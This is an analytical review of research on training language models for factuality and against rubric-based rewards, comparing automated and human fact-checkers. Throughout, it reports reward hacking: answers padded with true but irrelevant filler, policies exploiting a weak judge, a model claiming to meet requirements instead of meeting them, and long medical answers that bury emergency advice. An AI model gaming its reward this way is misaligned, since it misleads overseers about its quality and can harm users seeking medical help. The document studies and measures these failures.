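For the shared benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained every method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a small LoRA adapter. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 TruthfulQA questions, which test whether models repeat common misconceptions. VeriScore scored long answers to 495 biography prompts and 253 AlpacaFact instructions. A relevance filter then removed credit for supported claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the question.

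| Model | TruthfulQA correct (%) | SimpleQA correct (%) | SimpleQA wrong (%) | Claims per biography | Biography precision (%) | After relevance filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 3.2 | 15.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
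| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 5.2 | 53.4 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 4.9 | 95.1 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

No method significantly beat the untrained model on the short questions. SimpleQA could hardly have shown an improvement in knowledge, because the untrained model refused 81 percent of the questions and got only 34 of the 1,000 right. The test does show a change in behavior. FactGRPO refused half as often as the untrained model and gave more than three times as many wrong answers. FAITH refused no questions and got 95 percent of them wrong.

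On long answers, Amatya and colleagues report two statistically significant gains, both on biographies after the relevance filter. They call the first, in FAITH's precision, an artifact because its biographies contained only 0.6 claims on average. The second is in FactGRPO's F1, which was 0.342, against 0.325 for the untrained model. This gain is tiny and disappears under a slightly different recall setting.

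Using adapters departs less from the original KnowRL and FAITH training than it seems to, because Ren and colleagues and Dong and colleagues also used LoRA. A bigger weakness in the evidence against the methods is that Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The closest to a repeat was a second FactGRPO run, made because the first had accidentally left out the relevance bonus. The two runs received the same grade on about 80 percent of the short questions and differed by less than two points on the long ones.

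The optimization was also weak for all the methods. For those with a separate supervised stage, the preference or reinforcement learning stage that followed changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than 3 points. Both large losses on TruthfulQA had already appeared after supervised training. The benchmark therefore compares five recipes at a modest budget. It provides little evidence of how the five rewards would affect a model under strong optimization, where one would expect the worst exploitation of a judge.

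### True but irrelevant claims, and one-word answers

When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the first FactGRPO model generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him. It followed this with a statement that garden designers consider climate and soil type, and the names of some famous designers. VeriScore accepted nearly all of this, and the factual part of the reward was 0.93 out of 1. For a request about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. The relevance bonus adds at most 0.1, so these answers would still have earned a high reward if it had been restored.

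Amatya and colleagues define filler as claims that are supported but do not address the prompt. They found that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims in an answer, and that 36 percent of its biographies contain filler. They describe this as reward hacking.

The loophole is clear, but the evidence that this model learned to exploit it is weak. Every method that wrote long answers had filler in 36 to 46 percent of its biographies, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. The relevance filter lowered biography precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model and only 4.1 for FactGRPO. On AlpacaFact, FactGRPO lost more than the untrained model, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. FactGRPO's reward also stayed flat through training, so the model had little chance to learn to exploit it. The padded answers in Chen and colleagues' own ablation are better evidence of exploitation.

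Another test supports the same conclusion. Amatya and colleagues scored each model's answers with each method's reward, leaving out FAITH's answers because they were too short to compare. FLAME's answers scored slightly lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model's did. KnowRL's training left its own reward almost unchanged, and FactAlign's raised its own slightly. FactGRPO's answers scored far higher than the other models' on FactGRPO's reward, but only because the other models did not use the required format and got the fixed penalty of −1. Most of these rewards do disagree with the benchmarks, as Amatya and colleagues say, but for most of the trained models the simpler explanation is that training failed to raise the reward.

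FAITH's very short answers have a different cause, its supervised training data. The untrained model's biographies averaged 274 words. After supervised training on question sets with short reference answers, they averaged 3 words, and still did after reinforcement learning. The reward did not reverse this because it counts any answer contained in the reference answer as correct.

Amatya and colleagues argue that long answers are a fair test because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as producing short answers and test only those, so the one-word biographies show how FAITH performs on a task its developers didn't test. Judged by precision alone, FAITH still produced the best biographies of the six models.

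### How much the scoring choices mattered

Apart from FAITH, no method raised VeriScore precision by more than 0.6 points on either set of long answers. Changing how the same answers were scored had much larger effects.

| Change to the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Apply the relevance filter | Precision falls 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on AlpacaFact (excluding FAITH) |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points (excluding FAITH) |
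| Set the recall target K from a different group of models | F1 shifts by more than 0.1 |
| Replace GPT-4o with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge of short answers | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |
| Leave out answers that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on AlpacaFact rises from 10 to 78 percent |

A shift that affects every model equally does little harm to a comparison. GPT-OSS-120B was more lenient on TruthfulQA than GPT-4o, but FactGRPO and FAITH still scored far behind. The choice of evidence is more worrying because it changed the ranking. With web search, FactGRPO and FLAME scored slightly below the untrained model on biographies. With Wikipedia, they scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A team that used only Wikipedia could have published this result as an improvement.

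Neither source of evidence is obviously right. Web search supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search did. Much of the 20-point drop may therefore come from facts that the Wikipedia article leaves out or that the retrieval step failed to find in it.

K is a different kind of problem. It is a median over all the models under test, so adding one model can change the scores of all the others. When the group included five versions of FAITH, which gave very short answers, K for biographies fell to 5 and the untrained model's F1 was 0.44. With K at 29, the same answers scored 0.33. The order of the models stayed nearly the same, but FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared at a K of 23. Chen and colleagues had already dropped this recall measure, calling K "semi-arbitrary," and reported the number of supported claims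 instead. *Only Say What You Know* keeps the measure and, as is usual, sets K from the models under test, so its F1 scores are hard to compare with anyone else's.

VeriScore is noisy even with every setting fixed. Two scoring runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Test questions can also change. FactAlign's benchmark has a version regenerated in 2026, and the same model's score on it differs by about 19 points from its score on the 2024 version. A precision figure copied from one paper into another's table can easily be off by more than the effect being studied.

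### The human audit

None of those comparisons shows whether VeriScore's individual verdicts are right. To check, two members of Amatya and colleagues' team independently labeled the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. The sample had 50 claims from each of the six models, with 200 claims from biographies and 100 from AlpacaFact, and included at most one claim from any answer.

They also spread the sample evenly over the four combinations of automatic labels (supported or unsupported, relevant or irrelevant). This gives more claims from the rarer combinations than a random sample would, and enough from each to estimate how often each kind of verdict is wrong. Because of this balancing, agreement in the sample is not the same as agreement over all claims.

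For each claim, an annotator saw the prompt, the sentence the claim came from and its neighbors, up to ten web search results and, for biographies, up to ten Wikipedia passages. The rules forbade outside knowledge and further searching. A claim counted as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it. "Cannot tell from evidence" counted as unsupported, as in VeriScore. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims, so extraction also goes wrong. In one answer, for example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them supported.

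Agreement between two sets of labels is usually reported with Cohen's kappa, because raw agreement can be high by luck. Suppose two annotators ignore the evidence and each marks two thirds of the claims as supported at random. They will both say "supported" for 4/9 of the claims and both say "unsupported" for 1/9, so they agree 56 percent of the time without having read anything. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

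κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The statistic κ is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two annotators in the audit agreed 78 percent of the time, and chance agreement was 56 percent, so their κ was (0.78 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.50.

| Comparison | Claims | Agreement (%) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 261 | 78 | 0.50 |
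| VeriScore with the first annotator | 261 | 80 | 0.58 |
| VeriScore with the second annotator | 289 | 75 | 0.49 |
| VeriScore with the annotators' consensus | 203 | 84 | 0.65 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. The consensus figure is higher partly because it excludes the 58 claims on which they disagreed, presumably the hard ones. When Song and colleagues validated VeriScore, three annotators reached a Fleiss's κ (the version for more than two annotators) of 0.73 on 50 claims. The later task may have been harder for people because a model had labeled half of the sampled claims irrelevant.

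The overall agreement does not show that VeriScore was much less reliable when it rejected claims than when it accepted them. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. These percentages imply about 32 errors on the 203 claims, of which about 28 were rejections of claims that the evidence supported. The 65 percent is based on roughly 80 claims, so chance could move it by about ten points in either direction, which is not enough to close the gap.

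VeriScore's precision is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, as Amatya and colleagues note. Its rejections are the unreliable verdicts, and on biographies it rejects about two thirds of what these models write.

These errors would also matter during training. A model rewarded by VeriScore loses credit for some claims that the search results support, and it could regain that credit just by wording the same facts more plainly.

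The relevance filter was less accurate. Its labels matched the consensus on 86 percent of claims, with a κ of 0.62. It was right about 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. Both annotators judged the rest of the removed claims, almost half, to be relevant. These errors make the drops in precision under the filter too large, and presumably also inflate the counts of filler, which rely on the same labels.

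Human labels thus corrected the size of two automatic measurements, but the audit tested only how well VeriScore judges claims against its search results, not whether those results are right. The annotators read the same results, so they would also miss a false claim that the results supported. There were only two annotators, both authors of the study, and one revised some labels after a check found blanks and rule violations.

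The larger gap is that the audit can't show whether a model learned to exploit VeriScore. That would require finding that VeriScore errs more often in the model's favor after training than before, but Amatya and colleagues report error rates only for all six models together, and 50 claims per model would hardly have supported a finer breakdown. Most of the models had also barely moved from their starting point, so they were poorly suited to such a test. The 97 percent figure is good evidence that VeriScore's acceptances can be trusted for lightly trained models. It is still unknown whether the figure holds for a model trained for thousands of steps to score well on VeriScore, as Chen and colleagues' was.

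## Automated fact-checkers compared with human fact-checkers

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore against careful human labels. There is also a serious case for testing human labels against automated verdicts. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both reported that when their automated fact-checkers disagreed with human annotators, the automated verdicts were usually more accurate. DeepMind's checker was also about 20 times cheaper than human annotators. If these results hold generally, human checks make a factuality evaluation slower, more expensive and less accurate.

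### How people checked biographies in 2023

DeepMind's result depends on human labels that Min and colleagues collected for FActScore. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, ranging from famous to very obscure and coming from four regions of the world. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (a language model with web search) each wrote biographies of these people. InstructGPT then broke every biography into single facts, and annotators corrected the lists, splitting facts in 18 percent of cases and merging them in 34 percent.

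A second group of freelancers labeled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, using English Wikipedia as their only source. They listed fact-checking as their expertise on the freelance marketplace Upwork and had passed a two-hour qualification test. For a tenth of the biographies, two freelancers labeled the same text. They agreed on 96 percent of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, 90 percent in ChatGPT's and 88 percent in PerplexityAI's.

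About 70 percent of the disagreements concerned debatable facts. One annotator might count Chadwick Boseman as a producer because he produced a single music video, and another might not. Plain mistakes caused 21 percent. In a separate sample of 30 PerplexityAI facts labeled as unsupported, Min and colleagues found that 3 labels were wrong, typically because the evidence was missing from the person's own page. For example, the article on the newspaper Românul lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but the article on Arbore does not mention the paper.

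### SAFE against the human labels

In 2024, DeepMind's researchers ran SAFE on the same facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE gave the same label as the annotators on 72 percent of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76.

If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93 percent of all the facts (72 + 0.76 × 28) and the annotators on at most 79 percent. The gap is too wide to be due to the small sample. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. This is a little unfair to the annotators, who were freelancers with fact-checking experience and had passed a test, but they did not work under the conditions of a professional fact-checking desk.

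The result is hard to reconcile with how often the annotators agreed with each other. It implies that they mislabeled about 21 percent of the facts (0.76 × 28). If their mistakes had been independent, two annotators would have agreed on at most two thirds of the facts, but they agreed on about nine tenths. They must have made mostly the same "mistakes," which suggests that the rules they followed were more to blame than carelessness.

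The human annotators were at a clear disadvantage because they had to mark a fact as unsupported if Wikipedia lacked it, while SAFE and the DeepMind researchers who settled the 100 disagreements used the web. Annotators could therefore follow their instructions and still be wrong by the researchers' standard. This probably explains only part of the gap. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people, they found support for just 3. Different ideas about which facts were irrelevant may explain some of the rest.

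To settle disagreements between SAFE and the human labels, the researchers made their own labels using better evidence. SAFE was more accurate than the original labels when judged against this second set of human labels. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust cheap labels from a single source, but it still relied on people to establish the truth.

The researchers also examined only disagreements between SAFE and the annotators. If both accepted a false claim, nobody looked at it again, and it counts as correct in the 93 percent above. A model trained against SAFE could raise its reward with false claims that both the judge and a hurried human checker accept.

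### A developer's check of its own grader

OpenAI made a similar argument for its own grader in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on testing that accompanied the model. The grader, a language model with web access, extracted the claims from answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use and looked for errors. People independently judged the extracted claims and agreed with the grader on 75 percent of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more genuine errors than the people did.

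*Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's system card, shows that the grader marked 4.5 percent of claims as wrong for gpt-5-thinking, 12.7 percent for the older o3, 9.6 percent for gpt-5-main and 12.9 percent for GPT-4o. Disagreement on 25 percent of claims is surprisingly high compared with those rates. If the grader marked 10 percent of a sample as wrong, people would have had to mark at least another 15 percent to disagree that often, even if they accepted every claim the grader marked. The sample may have contained unusually many doubtful claims, in which case agreement on ordinary claims would be higher than 75 percent.

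OpenAI does not report how many claims the validation covered, what qualifications the checkers had, or how often each side was right. Without the last figure, the inspection is much weaker evidence than DeepMind's 76 out of 100.

It is also unclear whether any of the checked answers came from a model trained against this grader or a similar one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to hallucinate less but does not specify the reward it used. For sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), it says it scored responses and used the score as a reward. If it did the same for factuality, the validation would need to include answers from the trained model.

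In a second test in the card, o3 graded long answers to LongFact and FActScore prompts. It listed the relevant claims, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. If o3 had favored its own answers, it would have understated this difference, so self-preference cannot explain the result. OpenAI does not report comparing o3's factuality grades with human labels.

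### How accurate are human fact-checkers?

People agree more often on simple questions than on whole news stories. Annotators for *SAGE* (2025), which tests judges with and without web search, agreed on 97 to 98 percent of answers to two sets of short factual questions. In a study that Lab Manager covered, three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news stories, and all three agreed on only about 49 percent of them.

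Human mistakes also end up in the benchmarks that researchers use to test automated fact-checkers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. The task in each example is to decide whether a document supports a statement. They ran four language models on the examples and found 344 where a model contradicted the human label and three model judges approved its reasoning. Five of the researchers inspected these 344 by hand, with two researchers checking each example.

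They concluded that the human label was wrong in 117 cases and the model in 68. The other 159 were ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck, a small specialized fact-checker, from second place to fifth among nine models.

The selection favored the models, since an example reached the researchers only if model judges found the reasoning convincing. The ratio of 117 to 68 therefore does not compare people and models fairly. The results do show that at least 6.7 percent of the original labels were wrong. The researchers' two annotators also found the examples hard to label, initially agreeing on only 52.4 percent of them despite spending about four minutes on each.

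The strongest evidence against human fact-checkers comes from specialist material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check deep research reports, the long reports that language models with search tools write on technical questions. The specialists proposed the questions, in areas where they had published, and picked the reports they felt most confident about. They also knew that hidden tests in the work would affect their pay.

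The hidden tests consisted of 143 claims with known answers. Huang and colleagues had introduced errors into 120 of them, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported. Working alone, the specialists got 87 claims right, or 60.8 percent, while rejecting every claim would have scored 84 percent. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes were on supported claims, so they missed at least 33 of the introduced errors.

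These errors imitated mistakes that real models make, but they were far more common in the test than in an ordinary report. The 60.8 percent therefore does not estimate specialists' accuracy on typical claims. It is still a strong reason not to treat one expert's first verdict as the truth.

### Where automated fact-checkers fail

Older automated fact-checkers did no better on those reports. Huang and colleagues tested several on 621 claims, including the 143 hidden ones, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model.

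| Fact-checker | Accuracy (%) | Supported claims it accepted (%) | Accepted claims that were supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5 | 37.0 | 71.9 |
| SAFE | 55.9 | 40.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 98.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 88.2 | 85.7 |

About 60 percent of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have beaten both VeriScore and SAFE. Both methods check a claim against short search snippets, and they often default to "unsupported" when the search finds nothing useful. Evidence for a technical claim is usually spread across a paper, so a snippet will not capture it. GPT-Researcher, an agent that searches repeatedly and combines what it finds, accepted almost every supported claim but also many false ones, because it treated text on the same topic as support.

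VeriScore's errors depend heavily on the material it checks. In the hand audit of 300 claims, almost all of its acceptances were correct, and its mistakes were mainly among the claims it rejected. On the specialist reports, 28 percent of its acceptances were also wrong. The errors introduced into those reports raise that figure, but a policy that has learned to write plausible technical falsehoods could produce similar material.

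DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' system, looks for whole documents and then asks detailed questions about each. Its score of 83.4 percent should be discounted somewhat because the specialists had revised the benchmark's labels after reading its verdicts and arguments. They could have accepted some of its errors and carried them into the labels. On SciFact, an outside benchmark of scientific claims, the system matched 84.6 percent of the labels. Huang and colleagues raised the estimate to 94.7 percent after examining the disagreements, but this procedure, like DeepMind's, misses any errors that the system and the labels share.

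Search snippets can also mislead a judge into accepting an absurd claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE accepted the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after five searches returned repetitive and misleading snippets. More searching does not help much if the results repeat the same misleading text. In another case, SAFE rejected a correct claim because the snippets lacked the necessary context.

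A judge without evidence has a worse problem, since it tends to accept the false claims it would write itself. Min and colleagues measured this by asking ChatGPT whether each fact in the biographies they studied was true, first from memory and then with Wikipedia passages. They also tried a small LLaMA model with Wikipedia passages, counting a fact as supported only if a second model accepted it too. The table shows the percentage of facts each method accepted.

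| Author of the biographies | Human annotators | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia | LLaMA and second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 | 41.1 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 90.1 | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 | 61.6 |

When ChatGPT checked facts from memory, it accepted 90 percent of those in biographies it had written, 32 points more than human annotators did. The gap was about 40 points for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, but only 3 points for PerplexityAI. As a result, ChatGPT's checks ranked ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, the reverse of the annotators' ranking. Giving ChatGPT Wikipedia passages to check against removed most of the inflation.

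*SAGE* found the same pattern on short questions. Without search, GPT-3.5 estimated the accuracy of its own answers at 0.81, while a comparison with reference answers gave 0.63. With search, its estimate fell to 0.64. These are old models, and newer ones have more factual knowledge, but the reason for the error still applies. A policy trained against a judge that works from memory can receive full reward for any false claim that matches an error in the judge's memory.

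The last column of the table shows a less obvious danger, which is that a judge's error can vary from model to model. The LLaMA method was within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but underestimated PerplexityAI by 10 points. For PerplexityAI, ChatGPT with Wikipedia was more accurate. FActScore's reported error rate of under 2 percent depends on choosing the right estimator for each model, and Min and colleagues needed human labels to identify it. None of these three models had been trained against FActScore, which did not exist yet. If the error can vary this much between such models, it can also change when training alters how a model writes.

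An average can also be accurate when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than the LLaMA method did, but most of its errors were wrong acceptances, while LLaMA's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly canceled out. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) also uses averages to compare a model judge with human experts. For a whole report, the judge's average score for how well the sources supported the claims differed from the experts' by 0.29 out of a possible 2. Such averages may be good enough for comparing systems but not for a reward, since a policy can exploit the answers that a judge overrates even if the judge underrates others by the same amount.

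### When the human label is the better standard

After the specialists had labeled the claims alone, Huang and colleagues showed them a search agent's verdicts and reasoning and let them revise their labels. The agent alone had been right on 73 percent of the 143 hidden claims. With its help, the specialists' accuracy rose from 61 to 80 percent. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised it to 90.9 percent.

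In the first round, the agent was wrong on 39 claims. The specialists had already labeled 23 of these correctly, and they kept the right answer on 19 but were misled by the agent on 4. They had initially mislabeled the other 16 too, and reading the agent's flawed arguments did not lead them to correct any. A person reviewing a model's verdicts is therefore useful mainly where the two make different mistakes.

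A second model can provide some of the same benefit. Huang and colleagues had one agent choose between its own verdict and another agent's, and its choices were more accurate than the other agent's verdicts alone. For ordinary answers from a model that has not trained against the judge, a strong search-based checker, perhaps with another model reviewing it, may well be a better standard than a quick human label. This is especially likely if the person can use only one source or has to check dozens of technical claims without help. Treating those human labels as the truth would penalize a model for correct answers that the person mislabeled.

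A human label is better than a model's when the checker can search as widely as the model, understands the subject and has time to read the sources. On a disputed claim, the most reliable label comes from such a checker who has read the evidence for both answers. But people who see the model's verdict before forming their own may adopt its mistakes, so checkers should label claims before seeing that verdict if the labels are meant to measure the judge's errors.

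Overall accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing between automated and human fact-checkers when the model being evaluated was trained against the automated judge. DeepMind's comparison used biographies written before SAFE existed, and OpenAI does not identify the models behind its validation sample, so neither result shows how a grader performs on answers from a model trained to score well with it. On such answers, the judge's mistakes will tend to be in the model's favor. A person with lower average accuracy can still be the better standard, as long as their mistakes are mostly unrelated to the judge's.

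## Training on model-graded rubrics, checked by other models

A second model could replace the human checker for much less money, provided its mistakes differ from the training judge's. Training on rubrics is a good test of this idea because in 2026 several groups trained models against one judge and scored the results with different judges.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Requests for medical advice and many other questions have no answer key. Developers can instead attach a rubric to each prompt, often with 20 to 30 criteria, each carrying a weight. A judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

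reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics also have negative weights for things an answer should avoid. Training then usually proceeds with GRPO.

Because the reward is a sum, meeting minor criteria can make up for missing a major one. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and an answer meets 10, including one for advising the patient to go to the emergency room, for a reward of 0.50. A second answer leaves out that advice but adds two minor reminders. It meets 11 criteria and earns 0.55, so the update favors it.

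An answer can earn undeserved reward because the judge misreads the rubric and credits criteria the answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. A better judge with the same rubric can catch the misreading, but it will miss whatever the rubric omits. Only a judge that works without the rubric or from other criteria can expose an omission.

### When the judge misreads the rubric

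*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the reward, regraded the answers with the same rubrics. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92 percent of both.

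Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine: new credits rejected (%) | Science: new credits rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39, rising to 65 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

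The panel's score for the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in rejected credits. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians and GPT-4.1 as the judge, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper puts the loss at 25 percent, but its own scores give 19.) The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

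The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with about 6,400 pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. Panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B 80 and GPT-4o-mini about 75. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits it gave that the panel rejected may have been correct. The case against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it matched the experts less well and the panel rejected a growing share of its credits throughout its training runs.

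In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a single stronger judge. They trained Qwen3-8B using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers against medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge that costs about 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2 percent. Claude's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 percent, and the gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

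A judge that was merely stricter would give lower scores throughout, so strictness can't explain why one curve falls as the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors might have changed as the model's writing changed, but the answers themselves suggest a real decline. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

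Their remedy is to drop a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy cannot rely on any one criterion. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable. With about half the criteria dropped, the average score Claude gave late in training was 30.1 percent on the medical benchmark, compared with 28.2 without dropout, and 57.4 percent on the science one, compared with 50.4. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit where Claude did not on 37 percent of all medical criteria and 30 percent of all science criteria, compared with 40 and 37 percent without dropout.

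Stopping early would have worked better than dropout. The peak scores without dropout were 31.2 and 67.5 percent, both higher than the late averages with dropout. But finding the peak requires a second judge or some other signal, because GPT-4o-mini's own score did not show the later decline.

A judge can sometimes catch answers it previously overrated if researchers already know which trick to tell it not to reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained one model to imitate answers written by a teacher that could see the rubric, then continued with reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B supplying the reward. The model increasingly claimed to have met the requirements instead of meeting them, and by step 600 a keyword search flagged such language in 75 percent of its answers. When Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers with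 an instruction not to credit mere claims of compliance, the model's overall score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404. A model trained with their own method lost only 0.005.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less likely those answers are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and its best point fell within 100 steps of the panel's. It can indicate when a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but it doesn't measure the rubric's quality.

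### When the rubric omits what matters

Using the strong judge largely solved the first problem in the medical run. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel of three judges compare answers from the trained and untrained models on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without them. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent without them. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

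| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6 percent. During training, the model went from meeting 28 percent of the presence criteria to meeting 43 percent, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 52 to 50 percent.

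The "rubric-free" judges still had a prompt that defined the qualities in the table and told them to pay special attention to false claims. It also instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Such a list resembles the trained model's failures, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller margin. The prompt supplied no evidence to check claims against, so the ratings for factual correctness depend on the judges' existing knowledge.

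The loss also varies with the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. This may be because its answers to those prompts grew by only two thirds. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench has more balanced rubrics, but that is a less likely explanation, because these ratings did not use a rubric and the model had not trained on HealthBench's.

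*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests for omissions with criteria instead of open-ended ratings. It describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a small Doubao model from ByteDance as the judge. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on criteria written for the specific question, the kind of score that training optimizes. "Appropriateness" is the score on held-out criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

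Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Another answer went on for more than 2,000 characters before advising a call to 911.

An experiment shows why the reward allows this. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

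### Omission or addition?

The two studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed decision. The latter study tests its explanation by retraining the medical model with different ways of combining the criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
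|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria rewritten as a few broad requirements | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Criteria rewritten as a single requirement | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Changing only how the criteria are combined recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 lost points, so summing them is part of the problem. Answers 42 percent shorter scored hardly any better on appropriateness, so length by itself is not the problem.

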